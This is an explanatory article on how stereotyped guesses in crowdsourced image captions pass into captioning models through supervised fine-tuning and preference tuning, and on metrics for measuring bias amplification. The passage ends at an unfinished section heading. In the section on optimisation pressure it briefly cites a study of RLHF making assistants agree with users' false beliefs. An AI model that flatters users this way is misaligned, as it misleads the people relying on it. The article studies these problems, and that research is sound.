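# How biases in human-written descriptions survive or grow under preference tuning

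## The two training stages and what can happen to a habit

An image captioning model produces a sentence describing a picture. Developers train such models on captions written by people, mostly paid crowdworkers, and people tend to add details that the picture does not show. One photograph in the Flickr30K dataset shows a bald man with crossed arms and a blond young woman, standing indoors and looking at each other. One of the five crowdworkers who described it wrote roughly that. Another wrote "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture", and a third described a manager discussing job performance with an employee. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) uses this photograph to argue that such details cannot come from the image alone, and that they suggest a man is more likely to be the manager and a woman the subordinate.

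Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of captions like these. Given a new photograph of a man and a woman talking in an office, the model outputs "A boss talks to a worker". Later the developer has the model produce two captions for that photograph, the same one and the plainer "A man and a woman talk in an office", and pays someone to pick the better one. The developer then uses many such picks to train the model a second time. After that, the model may guess that someone is a boss less often than before, about as often, or more often.

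The guess about who employs whom is an unwarranted inference, meaning a statement about the people or events in an image that the image alone does not support. Such inferences are often about jobs, family ties or motives. When people keep making the same kind of guess, it is a description habit, meaning a regular tendency in how they word descriptions.

Flickr30K, the source of the photograph, has over 30,000 images with five crowdsourced descriptions each. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a larger dataset, COCO Captions, which has just over a million captions for about 164,000 images. Workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk wrote all the captions, five for most images.

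### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs. Take the office photograph with the caption "A boss talks to a worker". The model takes in the image and the first word, "A", and assigns a probability to every word that could follow. Training then adjusts the model's internal weights so that "boss" gets a little more probability in that position, does the same for "talks" after "A boss", and carries on to the end of the caption. Over the whole dataset, training tries to make this quantity small:

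$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the input image, $y$ is the caption a person wrote for it, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to that caption.

The formula has no term for whether the caption is true. If writers guess a job in 30% of their captions for some kind of photograph, the loss is lowest when the model guesses in 30% of its captions too. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a version of this problem for text assistants: a developer may want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but certainly does not want the model to assert it in half of its answers. Pure imitation aims at exactly that. (Real models miss the target somewhat, in ways that have to be measured.)

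Text assistants go through the same stage with different examples. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had contractors write good answers and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference tuning trains a model towards outputs that somebody judged better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Judgements are therefore often easier to collect than well-written examples, which is one reason to use preference tuning. A comparison also includes an output to avoid, which an example lacks.

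The SFT model first produces two or more outputs for the same input. A person called a rater then compares them and says which is better. This gives a preference pair, which consists of the input, the chosen output and a rejected output. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having contractors rank four to nine outputs at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. If both captions guess that the man is a boss, the rater still has to pick one, and that choice gives no direct evidence about the guess. Direct evidence about a description habit comes only from a mixed pair, in which one output shows the habit and the other does not.

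Next the developer fits a reward model, a model trained on comparisons to give each output a score. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which says that the probability of a rater preferring output $a$ to output $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

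where $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the two scores. Say the reward model gives "A boss talks to a worker" a score of 1.2 and the plainer caption 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $1/(1 + e^{-0.8})$ is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that 69 raters in 100 will choose the boss. (The numbers are invented and could just as well run the other way.) Only the difference counts. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction.

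Fitting runs this calculation backwards, from the raters' choices to the scores. For each pair in the data, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. With a difference of 0.8, the loss is 0.37 if the rater picked the boss caption and 1.17 if the rater picked the other. If 69 of 100 raters pick the boss caption, the average loss is lowest when the difference is 0.8, so a well-fitted reward model scores the boss caption roughly 0.8 higher than the other.

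The records don't include the raters' reasons for their choices. One rater may choose the boss caption because it reads better and another because the guess seems right, but their records are identical. The reward model learns whatever features of the text predict the choice.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

With a reward model in hand, a developer could simply train the captioning model to score as high as possible. This tends to go wrong. The scores are reliable only for text resembling the text that raters compared, and a model chasing the top score may collapse into a few stock answers. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which preference tuning starts. The usual objective, in the form Rafailov and colleagues give, is

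$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's outputs. The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term measures how far the tuned model $\pi$ has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average, over the tuned model's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

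It is often easier to use the inverse, $\lambda = 1/\beta$, or optimisation pressure, which measures how strongly tuning favours high reward over staying close to the reference model. Notation varies between papers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a mathematical study of why assistants come to agree with users' false beliefs, uses β for the pressure itself, so a large β means strong optimisation there but weak optimisation in most other papers.

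The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}$$

The ideal solution multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the reference model produces the boss caption and the plain one equally often, and the scores differ by 0.8 as before. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the split between them moves to 52:48. At $\lambda = 1$ it becomes 69:31, the same as the split among raters, and at $\lambda = 10$ it is about 3,000 to 1. Developers have used that last setting in practice. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) examined gender bias in language models tuned with $\beta = 0.1$, which is $\lambda = 10$. An actual training run only approximates the ideal solution, so the 3,000 should not be taken literally. A habit also covers many captions, not just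 two, so how far it moves depends on the reward gap, which is the average reward of outputs with the habit minus that of outputs without it.

The solution also shows that the second stage depends on the first. The reference model is normally the SFT model, and if it gives a caption zero probability, the tuned model does too, however high the reward. The SFT model usually also wrote the captions that the raters compared. In that case, raters can favour a plain description only if the SFT model sometimes produces one.

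### PPO, DPO and best-of-N

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm in the classic recipe. During training the model keeps producing new outputs, the reward model scores each one, and the training program subtracts the penalty from the score. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make outputs with a high net score more likely. The reward model's scores replace human ratings of these outputs, so Ouyang and colleagues could run PPO on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels.

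Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution above can be turned round, so that the reward appears as $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, plus a constant that depends only on the input. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the preference pairs and the two models alone:

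$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y^{+}) - s(y^{-})\big)\big]$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the chosen output, $y^{-}$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The score $s(y)$ is the reward without its constant, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio just given. Training makes the chosen caption more likely and the rejected one less likely, each relative to the reference model, and the updates are largest for pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order. Standard DPO learns only from a fixed collection of caption pairs and generates no new captions during training, though training on these pairs can also change how likely the model is to produce other captions. PPO, by contrast, can generate captions that no rater saw and reward them based only on the reward model's score.

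Best-of-N involves no training of the captioning model at all. The model produces N captions for a photograph, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With N at 1 the reward model has no influence, and as N grows the winner comes from further up the range of scores, so N does the work that λ does in the other two methods. The captioning model itself stays as it was. Any change in a habit belongs to the combination of model and reward model, and disappears when the developer switches the selection off. (If the developer fine-tunes the model on the winning captions, that is rejection sampling, which does change the model.)

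Lambert lists three methods that developers apply after a model's initial training: SFT, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The third suits mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer. A program can rarely check a caption for a photograph of two people talking, so someone still has to judge it.

### Caption writers and raters

A caption writer produces text, while a rater chooses between finished texts. The same person can do both, as the team of about 40 contractors behind InstructGPT did when they wrote example answers and also compared outputs. But the tasks are different enough that a habit in one doesn't necessarily show up in the other. A writer starts with an empty box and writes whatever comes to mind, including a guess about who is in charge. Someone who would never write "boss" may still pick a caption that uses it because the alternative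 is clumsy. Someone who guesses freely when writing may notice that the guess is only a guess when they see it next to a plainer caption.

Raters' choices can also shape the model before preference tuning begins. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, for example, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran SFT on the chosen answers from a set of preference pairs before applying PPO or DPO.

A language model may now write the examples or rate the answers. Lambert reports that large sets of machine-written examples work best for SFT on most tasks. For rating, Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, in which a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers. Nobody outside the leading developers knows the balance of human and machine judgements used to train their latest models.

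### Corrected, surviving or amplified

Measuring what preference tuning did to a habit requires captions of the same images from the model before and after tuning, and the same method of detecting the habit in both sets. The habit is corrected, wholly or in part, if it weakens, survives if its strength stays about the same, allowing for chance variation between samples, and is amplified if it grows stronger. For guessed jobs, strength can be the share of captions that contain a guess. Marking means mentioning a trait such as race or gender for some groups but not for the group treated as the default. Measuring it requires a comparison between groups, because a model that mentions everyone's ethnicity less often may still mention it mostly for the same people.

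Whether a habit has been amplified also depends on the baseline. If writers guess a job in 30 of 100 captions, the SFT model in 40, and the model after preference tuning in 35, the final model has amplified the habit relative to the writers. Shapira and colleagues use "amplified" to mean an increase over the previous stage, which here would require more than 40. By that standard, SFT made the habit worse and preference tuning partly corrected it.

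## What caption writers add that the image does not show

Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier built Flickr8K, a smaller dataset that later became part of Flickr30K, by giving crowdworkers pictures without background information and asking them to describe the people, objects, scenes and activities. They wrote in 2013 that the resulting descriptions "focus only on the information that can be obtained from the image alone". In the 2016 paper on Flickr30K, van Miltenburg called this an untested assumption and collected evidence against it.

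The main example is the photograph of the bald man and the blond woman, image 8063007 in Flickr30K. Its other two captions are "A hot, blond girl getting criticized by her boss" and "Sonic employees talking about work". By van Miltenburg's count, four of the five captions go beyond the image, and all four set the scene at work. Three of them include a boss or manager, two explicitly describe the woman as the subordinate, and none describes her as the boss.

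Rashtchian and colleagues had already complained in 2010 that some crowdsourced descriptions were speculative, which made the data less consistent. Van Miltenburg has nearly the opposite worry, that writers who share a stereotype make the same guess and a model can learn it. If every writer guessed something different, there would be little pattern to learn.

### Six kinds of guess

After looking through part of Flickr30K, van Miltenburg sorted the unwarranted inferences into six types:

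- Activity: the "stern lecture" and the talk about job performance in image 8063007.
- Ethnicity: writers call dark-skinned people African-American whether or not the photograph comes from the United States, and they call people who look Asian Chinese or Japanese.
- Event: people are sitting in a gym, and the caption has them watching a game, though any sort of event could be going on.
- Goal: a man fastens his climbing harness "in order to have some fun".
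- Relation: older people near children become their parents, small children become siblings, and a man and a woman become lovers.
- Status or occupation: college-aged people become students, and a man in a workshop becomes a graphics designer.

Any of these guesses could be true. The pair in image 8063007 may well be a manager and an employee, but the picture doesn't show whether they are.

The list shows which guesses occur but not how common each one is. For a rough idea of scale, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2018), in *Talking about other people*, cite Face2Text, a dataset of longer descriptions of faces, where 46% of the descriptions that its makers checked mention some inferred property. They also sorted about 3,400 different Flickr30K labels for people into 20 categories, including religion and social group (for example, "unemployed" and "middle class").

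### Who gets an ethnicity

Marking is harder to spot than a wrong guess, because a caption that mentions a black baby may be perfectly accurate. Van Miltenburg looked for it in captions of babies. One step was a search for captions with phrases such as "Asian baby" or "white baby". The other was to sort by hand all 697 images whose captions contain the word "baby". They showed 504 white, 66 Asian and 36 black babies (the other 91 had no baby or fitted none of these groups). Combining the two steps gives these rates:

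| Babies | Images | Images with a marked caption | Marked captions, at five per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 (1.0%) | 5 of 2,520 (0.2%) |
| Asian | 66 | 3 (4.5%) | 9 of 330 (2.7%) |
| Black | 36 | 4 (11.1%) | 8 of 180 (4.4%) |

Each white baby with a marked caption had only one such caption, while the marked Asian babies had three on average. But the comparison rests on 12 images, and even black babies went unmarked in 32 of 36 images. If marking had nothing to do with race, a gap as large as the one between white and black babies would appear by chance about twice in 1,000 tries. A gap as large as the one between white and Asian babies would appear about once in 20, which is much weaker evidence. The Asian count also includes captions that mark the mother instead of the baby, and the search would have missed "a Chinese baby".

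Baby photographs also differ in setting, clothing and much else, and any of this could prompt a writer to mention ethnicity. In *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019) removed nearly all of this variation by using 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and looks straight at the camera with a neutral expression against a white background. For each portrait, three crowdworkers in the United States and three in India gave ten labels of one or two words each.

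Among the American workers, 58% of responses to images of Asian men and 62% of those to images of Asian women included a label for race, ethnicity, nationality or religion. The figure was 42% for black men, 40% for black women, 39% for white men and 28% for white women. Across both countries, Asians were labeled this way reliably more often than every other group, and black men reliably more often than white people and Latino men. Black women did not differ reliably from white people.

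So white people were often labeled by race here too, probably because ten labels are a lot to come up with for a face and a grey T-shirt. Counting only the first label, the figures are 15% for Asian men and 12% for Asian women, compared with 5% for white men and 2% for white women. The relative gap is much wider for the first label than for all ten, and a one-sentence caption is probably closer to the first few labels than to the full list.

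About half of the responses also included at least one abstract label, such as "calm" or "diligent". These labels are guesses, since the people pictured had deliberately blank expressions. Otterbacher and colleagues found no reliable difference between groups in labels for personality traits or emotions, so workers can guess at people's character without treating groups differently.

*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared Dutch, German and English captions of the same 1,014 Flickr30K images, with 5,070 captions per language. Writers in all three languages often marked the ethnicity of people who were not white. The Dutch and German writers marked white people's ethnicity only to contrast them with someone of another ethnicity in the same picture, and the English captions had only five exceptions to that rule.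 Writers in all three languages also made unwarranted inferences, such as taking an older woman with an infant for the grandmother, and one German writer described two air stewards in pantsuits as lesbians.

A plausible explanation is that people leave out whatever is normal where they live. White people are the majority in all three countries, so this comparison can't test the idea, but two observations from Asia fit it. Japanese crowdworkers who described the mostly Western photographs in COCO kept calling things "foreign" and "overseas" until the researchers told them not to. English writers described a woman taking a photograph as Asian, while Chinese writers described her as middle-aged. Van Miltenburg and colleagues call their explanations hypotheses, since a study of existing captions can't show why anyone wrote them.

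### Athletes and skin tone

Writers can also leave out something that the image plainly shows. *Run Like a Girl!* (Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda, 2023) used ManyNames, a dataset in which about 31 people on average named each pictured object or person. For one woman on a surfboard, 16 people wrote "woman" and 14 wrote "surfer". For a male surfer, 24 wrote "surfer" and 6 wrote "man".

The analysis covered all the pictures of people for whom at least one response named the sport ("surfer", "tennis player") and at least one named the gender ("man", "girl"). On average, sports names made up 34.9% of these responses for the 527 pictures of women and girls, and 46.2% for the 1,219 pictures of men and boys. The remaining responses were all gender words, so people named the gender 65% of the time for female athletes and 54% for male ones. A model trained on the names people gave reproduces this gap.

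A weakness of the analysis is that it accounts for gender but not for the sport shown. The sports names include "batter", "catcher" and "pitcher". If male athletes appear more often in baseball pictures, and caption writers tend to use specific names for baseball players, some of the 11 points may come from baseball. The surfer pictures suggest that baseball doesn't explain all of the difference, but there are only two of them.

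The best evidence for COCO, the larger captioning dataset, comes from Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*. They had crowdworkers record the apparent gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in 15,762 images. Lighter-skinned people were 7.5 times as common as darker-skinned people, and only 226 of the images were of darker-skinned women.

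Zhao and colleagues then searched the captions for racial terms. Writers used one for 0.03% of the people who appeared white and 0.54% of those who appeared Black, a rate 18 times as high. These rates are estimates because the captions came from a different part of COCO than the skin-colour records, and the researchers assumed that both parts have the same mix of people. When writers called someone white, the caption also mentioned a person of another race about 27% of the time.

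The corresponding black-to-white ratio for babies in Flickr30K was about 22. The overall level of marking was about eight times higher than in COCO. Different pictures and counting methods could explain some of that difference, but it seems that two datasets can differ very little in whom writers mark even when they differ a lot in how much writers mark.

Racial terms are rare in COCO, so Zhao and colleagues also checked whether captions differ in other ways. They blanked out the people in each image, paired images of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people by how similar the rest of the scene was, and kept the closest 40% of the pairs (876 images). An image classifier could not tell the two groups of scenes apart. They also tested a classifier based only on which of 100 common words a caption used, with racial terms removed. Given one caption from each group, it would rank them correctly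 about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Captions of lighter-skinned people were also more positive, by a statistically reliable but very small margin (0.073 against 0.059 on a scale from −1 to 1).

Blanking out the people to match the images also removes their clothes, posture and much of what they are doing. Two street scenes can match closely even if one shows a skateboarder and the other a man in a suit, and their captions should differ regardless of skin colour. The 62% is therefore an upper estimate of how much of the wording depends on skin colour itself.

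### Instructions and writers

Some of these habits may come from the instructions the writers were given. If so, a developer could remove them by rewriting those instructions.

The Flickr30K captions suggest that telling writers not to speculate doesn't always stop them. The instructions, which van Miltenburg and colleagues reprint in their study of labels, include "Do not make unfounded assumptions about what is occurring". Writers who were given that rule still described a boss and a stern lecture. Otterbacher and colleagues asked for labels that describe the image content, and the responses included "diligent", which is a judgment about character.

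COCO's rules are more specific, but they don't forbid guessing a job or a family tie. Chen and colleagues told writers not to describe unimportant details, what might have happened in the past or future, or what a person might say, and not to give people proper names. Captions also had to have at least eight words, so "A boss talks to a worker" would break the rules, but only because it is two words too short.

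Other datasets set different limits on what writers may infer, as the side-by-side instructions in Berger and Ponti (2024), *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, show. Writers for STAIR Captions, a Japanese counterpart to COCO, had to describe only what the image shows and leave out emotions and opinions. Writers for Crossmodal-3600, which has captions in 36 languages, could make any reasonable assumption that the image did not contradict. The Crossmodal-3600 guidelines give "families" as an acceptable description of a group that seems to include adults and children. They also prefer "young boy" to "young child" and "young child" to "person", which amounts to a request for gender and age. A caption that counts as an unwarranted inference on van Miltenburg's list can therefore be what writers for another dataset were asked to produce.

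There is some direct evidence that the wording of the task affects what writers add. *Collecting Image Description Datasets using Crowdsourcing* (2014) reports that workers asked to "describe" images used their imagination, and that asking them to "transcribe" the scene instead produced more objective text, but it gives no counts. The new instructions also told workers that a good description is one that others are likely to provide, which would discourage unusual guesses but could easily encourage common ones.

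Otterbacher (2018), in *Social Cues, Social Biases*, ran an experiment on task design. White American crowdworkers described photographs of bartenders, firefighters and police officers, with one black man, one black woman, one white man and one white woman for each job. Half of the tasks also displayed three "popular tags", "smile", "strong" and "clever", which Otterbacher had made up and used for every picture. Without the tags, the only difference in subjective wording was that writers used more of it for the white bartenders than for the black ones. With the tags, writers also used more subjective wording for male bartenders and firefighters than for female ones, and white men used more of it for other white men.

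Each combination had only one photograph, so a difference between black and white bartenders could be due to the particular photographs used. That can't account for the change between the two versions of the task, because both used the same photographs. But Otterbacher analysed the two versions separately and did not test the change itself, so the evidence for it is only suggestive.

Pay and rejection probably matter too. In the three-language study, Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that a worker with a dull picture still has to write something, and might not get paid for a caption that is too general. Ethnicity is an easy detail to add. The ten-label experiment fits this explanation, since only 3 to 5% of first labels were abstract, but about half of the complete responses included an abstract label.

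None of these studies gave the same photographs to similar writers under different instructions and then counted the inferences, so we can't say how much the instructions contribute and how much the writers' own assumptions do. The most natural reading of the evidence is that the task mostly determines how many inferences writers add, while their sense of what is normal mostly determines whom they make them about. The popular-tags experiment is the main reason to doubt this, because a small change to the task seems to have affected whom writers made inferences about as well. Either way, a general warning against assumptions doesn't work well. Banning particular words may work better, and Zhao and colleagues recommend something similar, which is to tell writers not to label gender or include racial terms.

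### The case for inference

A ban like that can produce descriptions that contain nothing unwarranted but are nearly useless. In 2016, for example, Facebook introduced automatic descriptions for blind users, and an artist later ran famous photographs through the system. As Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021) recount in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, it described the picture of President Kennedy's car in Dallas moments before the assassination as "Ten people, car".

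Ordinary description depends on knowledge that isn't in the picture. One Flickr30K photograph shows the back of a street organ in a Dutch shopping street. All the Dutch writers recognised it, while English-speaking writers described it as a yellow truck or a "strange looking wood trailer". The Dutch captions contain more outside knowledge and are better.

Van Miltenburg doesn't argue for deleting every bias from the data. Cleaned captions may no longer represent how people describe things, and a system that interprets people's language has to account for the fact that "baseball player", for instance, usually refers to a man. On this view, developers should suppress stereotypes in systems that write descriptions but may want to keep them in systems that interpret descriptions. Another option is to collect caption writers' guesses separately. For the *HL Dataset* (2023), researchers took about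 15,000 COCO images with people in them and asked crowdworkers to rely on their own interpretation in saying where the picture was taken, what the person was doing and why. The dataset pairs these answers with the plain COCO captions, so developers can choose which to train on.

The people who most depend on image descriptions often want to hear about identity. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) summarises research which found that blind and low-vision users want to know people's gender on all kinds of websites, and details such as hair colour on dating sites, but rarely want subjective details. In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, and who therefore knew about wrong labels both as users of descriptions and as people being described. They wanted more information about appearance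 than they were getting, but not in every description, and they thought the right words depend on what the describer knows about the person.

This request for accurate information gives little support for guessing. A blind reader can't check a caption like "a worker is being scolded by her boss" against the photograph and dismiss it, as a sighted reader can.

Organisations differ on whether descriptions should mention gender or ethnicity. Facebook left gender out entirely and required its system to be at least 80% confident before it displayed most concepts, and up to 98% for a few sensitive ones. The two museums that Hanley and colleagues studied permit gender terms when gender is evident and ethnic terms when the person's ethnicity is known. When it is not known, their guidelines recommend describing skin tone. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised both museums, explains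 that skin colour "can be seen, and the other one is inferred".

### A test for "unwarranted"

Bahram's distinction nearly works as a test, but the street organ example shows that it needs adjusting, because recognising an object is also a kind of inference. A better version would count a statement as unwarranted if a different and equally ordinary situation could have produced the same picture.

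A caption goes beyond the image if the scene could look the same without the caption being true. "A boss talks to a worker" does so, because two colleagues of equal rank can look the same standing in an office. So does "Chinese" for someone who merely looks East Asian, and "grandmother" where the image only supports "an older woman holding a baby". "Street organ" stays within the image, since hardly anything else looks like one, even if most writers have never seen one. "Surfer" also stays within the image when a woman is riding a wave, so caution can't explain why people call her a woman instead.

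Agreement between writers is no evidence that a statement passes the test, because three writers who all guess that someone is the boss may be relying on the same stereotype. People applying the test should therefore look at the image and not at the other captions. They will also have to decide how to handle guesses that are only probable. A woman with an infant is often the mother, and a developer might accept that guess if it is 95% likely to be right but reject it at 70%, much as Facebook did with its thresholds.

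This test can't detect marking, because that requires comparing descriptions of different groups, ideally in photographs that are otherwise alike. "Dark-skinned" can be accurate every time and still be marking if the same writers never use "light-skinned". One of the museums, Cooper Hewitt in New York, mentions skin tone in nearly all the example descriptions in its guidelines, which avoids marking without withholding information from the reader.

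People who apply these tests will disagree most about gender. Google removed "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service in 2020, arguing that appearance does not reveal gender, but many blind users list gender among the first things they want to know.

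## How bias amplification is measured

Bias amplification is the difference between how strong a bias is in a model's captions and how strong it is in the captions people wrote. Researchers have proposed several ways to compute it. Nearly all of them address gender, and nearly all compare a model with its training data. The same measures can compare a model before and after preference tuning, although some need changes first.

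### Counting pairs

The oldest measure counts how often two things occur together. It comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. (This is Jieyu Zhao, not the Zhao who studied skin colour in COCO.) The models in that paper output labels instead of sentences, so the inputs are simple: for each image, the gender of the person and the activities or objects shown. For an activity $o$ and a gender $g$, the bias is

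$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

where $c(o,g)$ is the number of images with both labels. If 66 of 100 cooking images show a woman, the bias of cooking towards women is 0.66. The trained model then labels new images, and the same calculation on its labels gives a second share. In the paper's example this is 0.84, so the amplification is 0.18. To get a single number for the whole model, the researchers averaged over activities, using for each one the gender that has more than half of the images:

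$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\,b^{*}(o,g)>1/|G|}\big[\tilde b(o,g)-b^{*}(o,g)\big]$$

Here $b^{*}$ is the bias in the training data, $\tilde b$ is the bias in the model's outputs, $|O|$ is the number of activities and $|G|$ is the number of genders. The score takes little work to compute, because nobody has to check whether the model's labels are right.

Bias amplification can be measured as the increase in a group's share of a label from the data to the model's predictions. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) uses small examples to show several ways this measure goes wrong. Suppose 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men are cooking, so women make up 80% of those cooking. A model that misses the ten men who cook raises the women's share to 100%, an amplification of 0.20. Another model finds those ten men but also labels the ten other women as cooking, which raises the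 women's share to 50 in 60, or 83%, an amplification of 0.03. Both models make ten mistakes that fit the stereotype, but the first model's score is six times the second's.

The more-than-half rule can be misleading when one gender is more common overall. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of its oven images, so ovens count as a male object under the rule, even though 56% is well below men's share of all the images. The model in the 2017 paper linked ovens to women more strongly than the data did, which counted as a reduction in bias of 0.10.

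The average can also pick up a model's general lean towards one label, even without a stereotype. That model labelled people as men in 75.6% of images when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off at which it outputs "man" until the two figures matched, the average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, so nearly all of it had come from this lean.

### Which way the bias runs

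Suppose a captioning model writes "a woman cooking" too often. Does seeing a woman make it write "cooking", or does seeing cooking make it write "woman"? The co-occurrence score is the same in both cases. Wang and Russakovsky therefore replaced it with two scores, one for each direction:

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\rightarrow}=\frac{1}{|A||T|}\sum_{a,t}\big[y_{at}\Delta_{at}-(1-y_{at})\Delta_{at}\big]$$

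$$\Delta_{at}=\begin{cases}P(\hat T_t\mid A_a)-P(T_t\mid A_a) & \text{for } A\rightarrow T\\ P(\hat A_a\mid T_t)-P(A_a\mid T_t) & \text{for } T\rightarrow A\end{cases}$$

$A$ is the attribute (here gender), $T$ is the task (the activity or object), and a hat marks the model's prediction. The switch $y_{at}$ is 1 if the group and the activity occur together more often than their overall frequencies would predict, and 0 otherwise. This corrects the problem in the oven example. When $y_{at}$ is 0, the formula flips the sign, so describing men as cooking even less often than they do in the data also counts as amplification.

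Suppose the test set has 100 photographs of women, 40 of them cooking, and 100 of men, 20 of them cooking. The model writes "cooking" for 50 of the women and 15 of the men, so the rates change by +0.10 and −0.05. Flipping the sign of the second change and averaging the two gives an $A\rightarrow T$ score of 0.075. The $T\rightarrow A$ score uses only the 60 photographs that show cooking. Women are in 40 of them, or 67%, but the model writes "woman" for 48, or 80%, so the score is 0.13.

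In the 2017 paper's keyboard example, the model amplified bias by labeling too many people at keyboards as men, not by predicting too many keyboards in images of men. Men's share of keyboard images rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the model's outputs. However, the model predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of the images of men, when 0.32% had one. It labeled people at keyboards as men 78% of the time, when 70% were men.

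A developer can remove $T\rightarrow A$ amplification completely by having the model write "person" instead of a gendered word. This doesn't reduce $A\rightarrow T$ amplification, the category that guessed jobs usually fall under. For example, the model could still write "boss" because it sees a man next to a woman.

Wang and Russakovsky also checked the scores by blanking out the people in COCO images, which in effect forced a model to guess gender from the surroundings. $T\rightarrow A$ rose from 0.027 to 0.049, as it should, and $A\rightarrow T$ fell slightly, from 0.001 to −0.005. The old score, which doesn't separate the two directions, rose from 0.010 to 0.019.

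This measure requires someone to supply the true labels for every test image. It still treats an image as a list of labels, so it can't distinguish "He has a ball" from "He does not have a ball."

### Letting a classifier search for gender

Anyone who counts pairs has to decide beforehand which pairs to count. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, had already found a way round this. They trained a classifier to guess a person's gender from all the other labels of the image at once. If it does better than chance, the labels leak gender, through whatever combination of objects happens to give it away. Leakage is the share of correct guesses:

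$$\lambda=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\big[f(Y_i)=g_i\big]$$

where $Y_i$ are the labels of image $i$, $g_i$ is the person's gender, $f$ is the classifier, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The classifier sees equal numbers of men and women, so chance is 50%.

On COCO, a classifier guessed gender correctly from the true labels 67.7% of the time, and from a model's outputs 73.2% of the time. The obvious amplification would be the difference, 5.5 points. But the model made many mistakes, and random mistakes hide gender. The researchers therefore flipped true labels at random until these were as inaccurate as the model's, and leakage from the spoiled labels was 60.4%. Amplification is the difference at equal accuracy $a$:

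$$\Delta=\lambda_M(a)-\lambda_D(a)=73.20-60.35=12.85$$

This correction improves the measure, but the comparison is not quite fair. The classifier for the data used yes-or-no labels, while the classifier for the model used the model's raw scores, which also reflect its confidence about each object. Some of the 12.85 points could come from that extra information. Measured leakage is also only a lower bound, since a better classifier might find more. It also doesn't show which way the bias runs.

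### Gender error and gender ratio

The two simplest measures designed for captions come from *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018). Gender error is the share of captions that call a woman a man or a man a woman. Neutral words such as "person" don't count as errors. Gender ratio is the number of captions with female words divided by the number with male words, so 30 captions with "woman" and 60 with "man" give 0.5. Later papers often divide male by female instead, which would give 2 in this example.

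An overall error rate can hide a large difference between groups. One model that Hendricks and colleagues tested had an overall error rate of 12.8%, but it misgendered 34% of the women and 4% of the men. The overall rate was closer to the rate for men because there were many more of them. The ratio of gendered words can hide even more, because a model can match the ratio in human descriptions exactly and still assign the words to the wrong people.

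Neither measure covers the rest of the caption, so a model that gets every gender right but describes every woman as somebody's subordinate would get a perfect score on both.

### LIC

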